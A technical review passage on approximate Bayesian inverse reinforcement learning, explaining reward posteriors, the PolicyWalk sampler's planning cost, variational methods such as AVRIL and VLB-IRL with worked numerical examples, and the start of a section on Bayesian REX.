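# Scalable approximate Bayesian inference over reward functions: variational and deep methods

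## What is a reward posterior, and why is it so costly to compute?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour, such as the turns a driver took or the treatments a doctor chose. From this record, the methods compute a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent values it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a single reward function that explains the behaviour.

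Much of the interest comes from engineering, where it is difficult to write down a reward function that produces the intended behaviour, but examples of good behaviour are often available. Methods that infer a single reward already work at scale. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation in Google Maps and vehicles in heavy traffic among their uses. Bayesian methods have mostly stayed in toy environments because they require so much computation. Judging how well a candidate reward fits the behaviour requires knowing how an agent with that reward would act, and the original Bayesian method solves a planning problem for every candidate to find out.

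### Markov decision processes and optimal Q-values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

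A robot can either pick up a coin worth 1 now, or walk one step for no reward and then pick up a coin worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the second plan is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should walk. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so the robot should take the first coin.

The 1.8 is an optimal Q-value: the expected discounted return of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Optimal Q-values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

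$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*.

The unknown Q* appears on both sides of the equation, and "planning" here means solving for it. Value iteration starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, about 90 passes over every state and action cut the error to a hundredth. Policy iteration takes fewer steps, but each requires more computation. It computes the value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and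 stops when no switch helps. In their exact form, both procedures need the transition probabilities and a table with an entry for each state. Neither is available for a video game seen as raw pixels, so reinforcement learning is used instead to train a neural network by trial and error, which can take hours or days.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, and the answer is not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits this example to Ng and Russell. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, in which the agent keeps returning to a state s₁, from which its action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.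 The reward may be at s₁, but it could just as well be at s₂ or s₃, with the agent returning to s₁ only to get there.

Some of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, since demonstrations that never enter a part of the environment may carry little or no information about the rewards there. But some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

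A method that returns a point estimate, a single best-guess reward rather than a distribution, therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. Popular rules select the reward that most separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives, or the one whose policy is as random as the data allow. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that such rules may exclude the true reward because it lacks the preferred property.

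A posterior weights the candidate reward functions by probability, and a learner can use those weights to choose which demonstration to request next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid in which the learner knows the map and the goal but not the rewards of the mud, water and lava squares. The learner holds a distribution for each of the three rewards and uses them to compute the starting square from which one more demonstration would give the most information. The paper also looks for a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, a probability that a single best guess of the rewards doesn't provide.

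A learner who cares only about expected return, however, can plan once, using the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for this mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. But computing the mean still requires the posterior, and the mean doesn't show how badly the policy could perform if the true reward is far from it.

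### The likelihood, the prior and Bayes' rule

To update beliefs about rewards one needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. A model of perfect choice is too strict, since a single slip by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward for good. The usual alternative is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β times its optimal Q-value). For a set D of n demonstrated state-action pairs (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), the likelihood of a reward R is then

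$$p(D \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)\right)}{Z_R(s_i)}, \qquad Z_R(s) = \sum_{b} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b)\right)$$

where b runs over all the actions available in a state, and the subscript on Q* is a reminder that every one of these Q-values depends on R. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. Researchers usually treat β as known. (Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into a constant, although it changes with R; the later papers write it out.)

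The prior p(R) expresses what one believes before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian one where most states probably have rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution for planning tasks, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}$$

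A one-step example needs no planning because the Q-value is just the reward. Suppose someone chooses A over B three times. Let β = 1, and let the reward difference d = R(A) − R(B) be −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third. Given d, the probability of choosing A once is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the probability of choosing it all three times is the cube of that.

| Reward difference d | Chance of choosing A once | Three times | Posterior |
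|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.391 | 0.73 |

The posterior column is the third column divided by its sum, 0.535, because the equal priors cancel. The point estimate is d = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the person chooses A next time. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.66. After three observations, there is still about a one in four chance that the person does not prefer A, and the point estimate leaves that out.

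With many states, even unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ only by some combination of two changes. One shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. The other, potential shaping, takes an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Shaping lowers Q*(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the choice probabilities, which depend only on differences between actions. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a table with one reward per state and action has 400 entries. Perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities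 fixes 300 differences and leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state. Along those directions, the prior alone determines the posterior.

This remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner inferred the reward, because all the remaining candidates rank policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have the right optimal policy. They also find that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact, while a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Even an exact posterior therefore depends on the assumptions used to compute it.

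### The original sampler and its inner planning loop

In the example above, p(D) was a sum of three terms. With one unknown reward per state, it is an integral over as many dimensions as there are states, and it generally has no closed form. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms avoid computing this integral by drawing samples from a distribution known only up to a constant. The basic algorithm, Metropolis-Hastings, keeps one current value, proposes a random change to it, and compares the densities of the old and new values. With symmetric proposals, it always accepts a more probable value, and accepts a less probable one with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The unknown p(D) cancels in this ratio.

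For the choice between A and B, the chain always accepts a proposed move from d = 0 to d = 1, since 0.391 exceeds 0.125, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.125/0.391 = 0.32. Run for long enough, it spends about 4%, 23% and 73% of its time at the three values. Successive samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them may be only as informative as far fewer independent ones. Proposing larger jumps doesn't easily fix this, because the chain then rejects most of its proposals. When the gradient of the density can be computed, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does better by using it to propose distant values that are still probable.

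Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, applies the basic recipe to reward functions, with one reward per state and values on a grid of spacing δ:

1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid.
2. Run policy iteration to find the optimal policy π for R.
3. Propose a neighbouring grid point R̃.
4. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R̃.
5. Check whether in some state another action now beats the one π picks. If not, π is still optimal and the Q-values from step 4 are the optimal ones. If so, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get the optimal policy and Q-values for R̃.
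6. Accept R̃ with probability min(1, posterior density of R̃ / posterior density of R), otherwise keep R. Return to step 3.

Steps 4 and 5 take most of the computation. The density in step 6 contains the optimal Q-values for R̃, so the algorithm needs a complete planning solution for R̃ before it can accept or reject it, and a rejected proposal requires as much planning as an accepted one. The check in step 5 reduces this work. While π stays optimal, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and can be updated quickly, and when π changes, Ramachandran and Amir expect the new policy to be only a few steps of policy iteration away. They also prove that with a uniform prior, and rewards scaled down in proportion to the number of states N, the chain comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, a bound that excludes the planning within each step.

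PolicyWalk's measured running time grows faster than the number of states. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed it on three square grids in seconds per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between successive samples. It took 0.86 seconds with 9 states, 9.00 seconds with 36 and 246.43 seconds with 144. The first fourfold increase in states made it about ten times slower, and the second about 27 times. Some recent work still plans inside the sampling loop. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer separate rewards for several demonstrators on a grid of 100 states. Each evaluation of their likelihood runs 100 rounds of value iteration, which takes up most of the runtime.

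This is an inconvenience on a grid, but it is prohibitive in an environment that needs reinforcement learning, because each proposal then requires training an agent. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single posterior sample for an Atari game would take more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, a chain of a thousand samples would take over a year. Starting each training run from the previous agent might help, but Brown and colleagues note that such transfer isn't guaranteed to speed up training.

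### Variational inference

The main alternative to MCMC is variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(R), for instance Gaussians with adjustable means and variances, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average under q of log(q/p), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The divergence from the posterior involves the unknown p(D), so the search maximises another quantity, the evidence lower bound:

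$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid R)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right)$$

The first term is high when q concentrates on rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. The bound equals log p(D) minus the divergence between q and the posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, changing q to raise the bound reduces this divergence by the same amount.

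In the example of A and B, leaving q at the prior gives a bound of −2.32. Putting all the probability on d = 1 fits the choices better, and the bound rises to −2.04 even after subtracting a penalty of log 3. Only the exact posterior reaches the maximum, log p(D) = −1.72.

Optimisation of this kind is usually much faster than MCMC and works with neural networks. Its drawback is that the approximation must come from a fixed family. A Gaussian, for example, cannot reproduce a lopsided posterior or one with two peaks, and Ramachandran and Amir expect reward posteriors typically to have several peaks. Variational inference does not by itself remove the planning either, because the first term of the bound still contains the likelihood, which contains Q*. Chan and van der Schaar explain that it also adds a difficulty, since gradient-based optimisation requires the gradients of the Q-values with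 respect to the reward, and differentiating through an entire run of reinforcement learning is impractical.

### Coverage, value at risk and conditional value at risk

An approximate posterior can overstate or understate the uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a method gives an interval for the reward in each state and claims a 90% probability that the true value lies inside. Coverage is how often the intervals contain the true value. If coverage is only 60%, the intervals are too narrow and the method is overconfident. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rewards, so researchers do it in simulated environments where they set the rewards themselves. Bajgar and colleagues (2026), for example, count the share of states in random gridworlds whose true reward falls within the 90% interval. The exact posterior has correct coverage on average if the true rewards come from the prior and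 the demonstrator follows the assumed model. The prior also has correct coverage under these conditions, even though it uses no demonstrations, so a useful method needs narrow intervals as well as good coverage.

Other measures concern a policy. Fix one policy, draw ten rewards from the posterior, and compute the policy's expected return under each. Suppose the results, in order, are

−30, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11.

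The mean is 3.2, which looks acceptable. Value at risk (VaR) is a low quantile of this list. The 20% VaR is the second-lowest of the ten values, 2. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction, so the 20% CVaR is the average of −30 and 2, which is −14. If the worst return were −300 instead of −30, the VaR would still be 2, but the CVaR would fall to −149 because it also reflects how bad the returns below the VaR are. Both measures reflect uncertainty about the reward, since each value in the list is already averaged over the randomness of the environment. Some papers apply the same terms to regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in which case the worst values are the highest.

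Both measures depend on only a few of the samples. The 20% CVaR here uses two, and a 5% CVaR from a hundred samples would use five. A stable estimate of the tail takes thousands of samples. Each sample requires solving a planning problem, so the original sampler can produce that many only in small environments.

### Four ways around the planning loop

Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) avoids separate planning runs by fitting a simple distribution over rewards and training a single Q-function alongside it. Brown and colleagues' Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation) changes the likelihood instead. It scores a candidate reward by how well that reward reproduces a ranking of whole trajectories, which only requires adding up the rewards along each one.

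Another approach starts from Q-values instead of rewards. Computing optimal Q-values from rewards requires a planner, but rearranging the Bellman equation gives the inverse Bellman operator, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max Q(s',a')], which converts Q-values into rewards with a subtraction and an average. ValueWalk, a sampler by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, proposes Q-values and uses this operator to compute the matching rewards.

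The approach that requires the least computation is to train several reward networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as if it were a posterior. If the networks learn from ranked trajectories, reward inference requires no planning. However, this procedure doesn't guarantee that the spread matches the distribution Bayes' rule would give.

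## Can a reward distribution and a Q-function be learned together?

The evidence lower bound still contains Q-values, which require a planner to compute. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) removes the planner by training two networks together. One outputs a distribution over rewards and the other outputs Q-values. An extra term in the objective keeps them consistent. AVRIL learns entirely from recorded demonstrations, without a simulator or known transition probabilities. Chan and van der Schaar designed it with medicine in mind, where researchers can't test treatments from a partly trained policy on patients.

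### From the evidence lower bound to a single Q-network

The reward network, or encoder, takes a state (and, in one version, an action) and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². These define a Gaussian distribution for the reward at that point:

$$q_\phi(R(s,a)) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\phi(s,a),\ \sigma_\phi^2(s,a)\right)$$

where φ stands for the network's weights. Because one network covers all states, the number of parameters does not have to grow with the number of states, and one can query the encoder even where the demonstrator never went. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one. Chan and van der Schaar chose Gaussians for simplicity, and more expressive distributions would fit into the same scheme.

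For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the evidence lower bound is then

$$\mathcal{F}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\left[\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(R)\,\|\,p(R)\right)$$

Here Q_R stands for the Q-values under the reward R. (Chan and van der Schaar define them for the demonstrator's own policy instead of the optimal one.)

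To raise this bound by gradient ascent, one would draw a reward from the encoder's distribution, compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, and differentiate that likelihood with respect to φ. The sampled reward is differentiable in φ because a Gaussian sample is μ plus σ times random noise. The step from R to Q_R is difficult because it requires a differentiable function that gives the correct Q-values, and their gradients, for any reward. Chan and van der Schaar point out that finding such a function is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, which only has to find the Q-values for one reward. Using a second network to solve for the Q-values of each sampled reward would only restore the inner planning loop.

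AVRIL therefore drops that function and uses a single Q-network, Q_θ, with its own weights θ, for the whole distribution of rewards. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this idea "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function is defined for one particular reward and cannot reflect a distribution of them. They aim instead for a policy that reflects the expected reward.

After this replacement, the likelihood depends only on θ and the divergence from the prior only on φ. Maximising their sum would train two unrelated models, a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's actions and a reward distribution identical to the prior. The link between them comes from the Bellman equation. On a recorded transition from state s and action a to state s' and action a', the Q-network implies a reward of Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a'). This resembles the inverse Bellman operator, but it uses the demonstrator's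 actual next action in place of the best one, and a single observed next state in place of an average. AVRIL requires the implied reward to be reasonably probable under the encoder's distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\phi\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\right)\right] < \epsilon$$

Chan and van der Schaar then turn this constraint into a term of the objective, with a weight λ in place of the threshold ε:

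$$\mathcal{F}(\phi,\theta) = \sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D} \Big[\underbrace{\log \tfrac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}}}_{\text{likelihood}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\right)}_{\text{prior penalty}} + \underbrace{\lambda \log q_\phi\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\right)}_{\text{consistency}}\Big]$$

AVRIL's objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, because its likelihood term contains no reward. In the bound, that term averages over rewards drawn from q_φ. *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026), which reuses AVRIL to train language models on a larger model's output, makes the same observation and describes the consistency term as an indirect repair.

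Raising AVRIL's objective doesn't guarantee a smaller divergence from the posterior, as raising an evidence lower bound would. In the earlier example, where someone chooses A over B three times, the log evidence was −1.72, which no lower bound can exceed. But a Q-network that puts A ten points above B brings the likelihood term to almost 0, and an encoder that stays at the prior incurs no penalty, so these two terms add up to about 0. The consistency term changes the total by an amount that depends on λ, and nothing in the derivation relates that amount to the divergence from the posterior.

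### One gradient step

Each training iteration draws a small batch of transitions from the record, estimates the objective from them, and moves φ and θ a small step along the gradient. A single transition (s, a, s', a') is enough to show what each term does.

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The Q-network outputs Q(s,a) = 1.4, Q(s,b) = 0.4 and Q(s',a') = 1.0. The encoder outputs μ = 0.1 and σ = 1 for the reward of taking a in s. The implied reward is 1.4 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.5, which is 0.4 above the encoder's mean. The Boltzmann formula gives a, the demonstrated action, a probability of 0.73. The table lists the slope of each term with respect to each output. A positive number means that the step raises the output.

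| Output | Now | Likelihood | Prior penalty | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) | 1.4 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.07 |
| Q(s,b) | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Q(s',a') | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| μ | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| σ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

The likelihood term widens the gap in Q-value between the demonstrated action and the alternative. The consistency term brings the implied reward and the encoder's mean μ closer together by lowering Q(s,a), raising Q(s',a') and raising μ. It also reduces σ, because the implied reward is already well within one standard deviation of the mean.

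The likelihood column is zero in both of the encoder's rows, so the demonstrator's choices affect the reward distribution only indirectly. They change the Q-values, which change the implied reward, and the consistency term then adjusts μ and σ.

Backpropagation uses these slopes to update the weights of both networks at once, so there is no inner loop. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that training is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need.

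### Behavioural cloning with a penalty on the implied reward

With the likelihood term alone, AVRIL would be behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The classifier scores each action but, as with potential shaping, leaves one constant per state undetermined. Reading the scores as Q-values removes this freedom, because adding c(s) to all the scores in each state s changes the implied reward by c(s) − γc(s'). Since the prior has mean zero, AVRIL tends towards constants that keep the implied rewards small. An exact posterior would still cover a range of constants, as wide as the prior allows, but AVRIL's single Q-network can represent only one set.

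Proposition 1 in Chan and van der Schaar's paper states the effect precisely. It assumes that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward and that the prior is a standard normal distribution. The prior penalty then becomes the following sum over the recorded transitions, where r̂ is the implied reward of a transition:

$$\sum_{D} \left[\frac{\hat r^2}{2} + g(\sigma^2)\right], \qquad g(v) = \frac{v - 1 - \log v}{2}$$

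The proof substitutes the assumed mean into the standard formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. An implied reward of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.125, and one of 2 gives a penalty of 2. Chan and van der Schaar call this a sparsity regulariser, although a squared penalty shrinks all the rewards and usually leaves few of them exactly at zero. The proposition also assumes that the encoder's mean equals the implied reward, but the constraint only keeps the implied reward reasonably probable under q_φ. In the gradient step above, for example, the encoder's mean was 0.1 and the implied reward was 0.5.

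Earlier imitation methods penalised the implied reward but could evaluate it only at recorded transitions. AVRIL's encoder is a separate function that one can query and plot anywhere.

The encoder can model the reward as a function of the state alone or of the state and action together. With a state-only reward, the encoder gives every action in a state the same reward distribution, so the consistency term favours Q-values that differ between actions because of where the actions lead. The Q-network must therefore account for the environment's dynamics, which behavioural cloning ignores. Chan and van der Schaar cite a result by Fu and colleagues that a reward is fully disentangled from the dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. With a state-action reward, the reward takes on some of the information about consequences that the Q-network would otherwise hold. Chan and van der Schaar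 expect this to hurt the policy but say that it may make the reward easier to interpret. A state-only reward also cannot represent an action as undesirable in itself, such as ventilation, which is a burden on the patient.

### What the encoder's variance measures

A single Q-function implies a single reward on each transition, so the consistency term is largest when the encoder puts a narrow peak on that number. Only the prior penalty keeps σ away from zero. A short calculation shows where the two balance. For a state-action pair whose implied reward is exactly zero, with the Q-network held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

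$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda \quad \text{for } \lambda < 1$$

and for larger λ the variance collapses to zero. The number of demonstrations does not appear in this result. The objective counts the prior penalty once per transition, so the penalty grows as fast as the other terms when data accumulate, whereas Bayes' rule counts the prior only once. With λ = 0.5, an action that the demonstrator took once and an action taken a thousand times both end up with a variance of 0.5.

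Randomness in the environment makes the problem worse. If an action can lead to different next states, its implied rewards vary around their average, and σ has to cover that variation. With λ = 0.5 and implied rewards that have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the best σ² is 1, the same as the prior variance. Even after a thousand observations, the encoder's uncertainty about this action would be the same as for an action nobody had ever tried. These figures assume that the encoder can set each variance separately. A neural network shares weights between states, so its variances will differ, but it optimises the same objective.

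In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues give a related reason for the narrowness. The true posterior must account for uncertainty about which policy is optimal, but AVRIL excludes that uncertainty by tying the rewards to one Q-function. They found empirically that AVRIL is overconfident and very sensitive to λ. Their method puts the distribution on the Q-values instead.

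The encoder's Gaussian also has no correlations between states. A reward function sampled from it has an independent error in each state, and these errors partly cancel along a trajectory. If the reward at each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 10 if the errors are independent, but 100 if they are perfectly correlated. A policy's value at risk computed from AVRIL's samples could therefore be too favourable even if the variance in each state were right.

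### The original experiments

The main test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that lists patients' conditions and treatments at one-day intervals. In one task, the method predicted whether clinicians put a patient on a ventilator. In the other, it also predicted whether they gave antibiotics, which makes four possible actions. The data contain no rewards, so Chan and van der Schaar used cross-validation to measure how well each policy matched the clinicians' actions in held-out records. All methods used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

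The comparison methods were behavioural cloning, ValueDICE (an adversarial imitation method adapted to offline data), RCAL (a classifier with a penalty on the implied reward), DSFN (a deep network version of margin-based inverse reinforcement learning) and EDM (energy-based distribution matching, the leading offline imitation method at the time). Earlier Bayesian methods were left out because they would have needed thousands of sequential training runs, each taking minutes. In the table, AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect ranking), and AP is average precision.

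| Method | Ventilator: accuracy | AUC | AP | Ventilator and antibiotics: accuracy | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.665 |
| ValueDICE | 0.879 | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.863 | 0.675 |
| RCAL | 0.870 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.669 |
| DSFN | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.856 | 0.670 |
| EDM | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.682 |
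| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.708 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.665 |

AVRIL had the best score on five of the six measures, and EDM had a slightly higher AUC on the ventilator task. AVRIL was more accurate than EDM by 0.9 percentage points with two actions and 3.8 with four. But these scores come from the Q-network and would look the same even if the encoder's variances were badly wrong. They also measure agreement with clinicians, whose choices may not have been best for the patients.

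The last row of the table reports a test of the reward itself. Chan and van der Schaar trained a new Q-network offline, treating AVRIL's learned reward as the true one. The resulting policy did somewhat worse than AVRIL and about as well as behavioural cloning, tying with the latter on two of the four-action measures. They conclude that the reward is effective for retraining. The result shows that the reward contains much of the information in the demonstrations, but the new policy could also have lost accuracy through the offline training, which they describe as a known weakness of learned rewards.

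They also checked whether the rewards were medically plausible. For an otherwise average patient, the learned reward for ventilation rose steeply as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average. In a second model, where the reward was a linear function of the patient's condition, blood pressure had the largest weight.

Chan and van der Schaar tested how few demonstrations AVRIL needs in three simulated control tasks. CartPole requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, Acrobot requires swinging a jointed arm above a given height, and LunarLander requires landing a spacecraft. AVRIL and the methods compared with it each received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from a pool of 1,000 produced by a trained agent, with only every 20th step kept (every fifth in LunarLander). Chan and van der Schaar ran each learned policy for 300 episodes and repeated the procedure ten times. AVRIL reached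 the trained agent's level in all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than the specialised imitation methods.

Only the last experiment compared the reward distribution with a known true reward. It used a 10 × 10 grid, small enough for tables to replace both networks, with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Heat maps show the true reward, the demonstrator's visits, and the encoder's mean and standard deviation. The scaled mean peaks correctly at the goal, but its worst errors are values of 0.8 and 0.5 at two cells whose true reward is zero. The standard deviation is at least high at both cells. Chan and van der Schaar report that the standard deviation is essentially the complement of the visits, low on the demonstrator's routes and high elsewhere. The goal is an exception, since it is the most visited cell but still has half the maximum standard deviation.

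This pattern results partly from the method's design, because the consistency term applies only to recorded transitions. Bajgar and colleagues object that using only expert data largely gives up an important advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning. For example, someone who knows a building's layout can infer something about a room that the demonstrator walked past without entering. For their own comparison, they therefore used the known dynamics to extend AVRIL's prior penalty and consistency term to every state and action.

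None of these experiments compares the encoder's distribution with an exact posterior, although a 100-cell grid is small enough for MCMC. In their conclusion, Chan and van der Schaar call for more exact methods or for guarantees on how far the approximation can diverge.

### A variational bound without a reward posterior

Some variational methods produce a point estimate of the reward rather than a distribution. One example is VLB-IRL, which Gui and Doshi (2023) introduce in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive a lower bound and train a reward network together with a policy.

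VLB-IRL gives each step a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the action was optimal, and estimates the probability of optimality in two ways. The first estimate comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The second applies a sigmoid function to the advantage r + γV(s') − V(s), where r is the reward and V(s) is the estimated value of state s under the learner's current policy. Training adjusts the reward network to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two estimates, so the reward rises for state-action pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.

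VLB-IRL's approximating distribution is over optimality, and the model has no prior over reward functions. The network can output a Gaussian for each reward. Gui and Doshi prove that the approximation error is at most a constant times the variance of that Gaussian, so the guarantee is strongest when the variance is close to zero. A variance that small can represent little uncertainty about the reward. VLB-IRL also needs access to the environment, because each round runs the current policy to collect new trajectories, then updates the classifier, the reward and the policy.

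It performs well as an imitation method. Gui and Doshi trained it with five random seeds per task and measured the true return over 50 episodes. With good demonstrations, it scored 268 on LunarLander, against the demonstrator's 267, and 5,422 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, against the demonstrator's 5,547. With noisier demonstrations, it beat the demonstrator by 11.7% on Ant and by 15.6% on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but scored below the demonstrator on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. On a task in which a robot arm feeds a person, it scored 88, compared with 118 for the expert and −30 for the next best method. Gui and Doshi acknowledge that they have not established how tight their bound is, that the method may not converge to the optimum, and that this kind of adversarial training can be unstable.

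### Later variational methods

Later work applies AVRIL in other fields. For example, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai et al., 2025) uses it to learn rewards for language models. Other methods keep a variational distribution over rewards but replace parts of the objective. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same evidence lower bound and keeps the penalty for moving away from the prior. It replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks whole probability distributions rather than their averages.

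*MAVRL* (2026) is closer to AVRIL, with a reward encoder and an auxiliary Q-function, but it can learn from several types of feedback at once. Each type has its own likelihood, and the encoder stays the same whichever types are available. In one example, it infers the rewards of a 10 × 10 grid from 2 demonstrations, 256 pairwise comparisons or 128 ratings. Its objective needs the auxiliary Q-function only for feedback that depends on action values, such as demonstrations under the Boltzmann model. For feedback that depends only on rewards, the likelihood can directly use rewards drawn from the encoder.

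## Can ranked trajectories replace the planning step?

Comparisons between whole trajectories are one kind of feedback that depends only on rewards. Bayesian REX, by Brown and colleagues, builds a reward posterior from such comparisons. It extends T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), an earlier method that fits a neural network reward to ranked trajectories and returns a point estimate.

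### A likelihood that needs only returns

Let 𝒫 be a set of pairs (i, j), each meaning that someone preferred trajectory τⱼ to trajectory τᵢ. Bayesian REX scores a candidate reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

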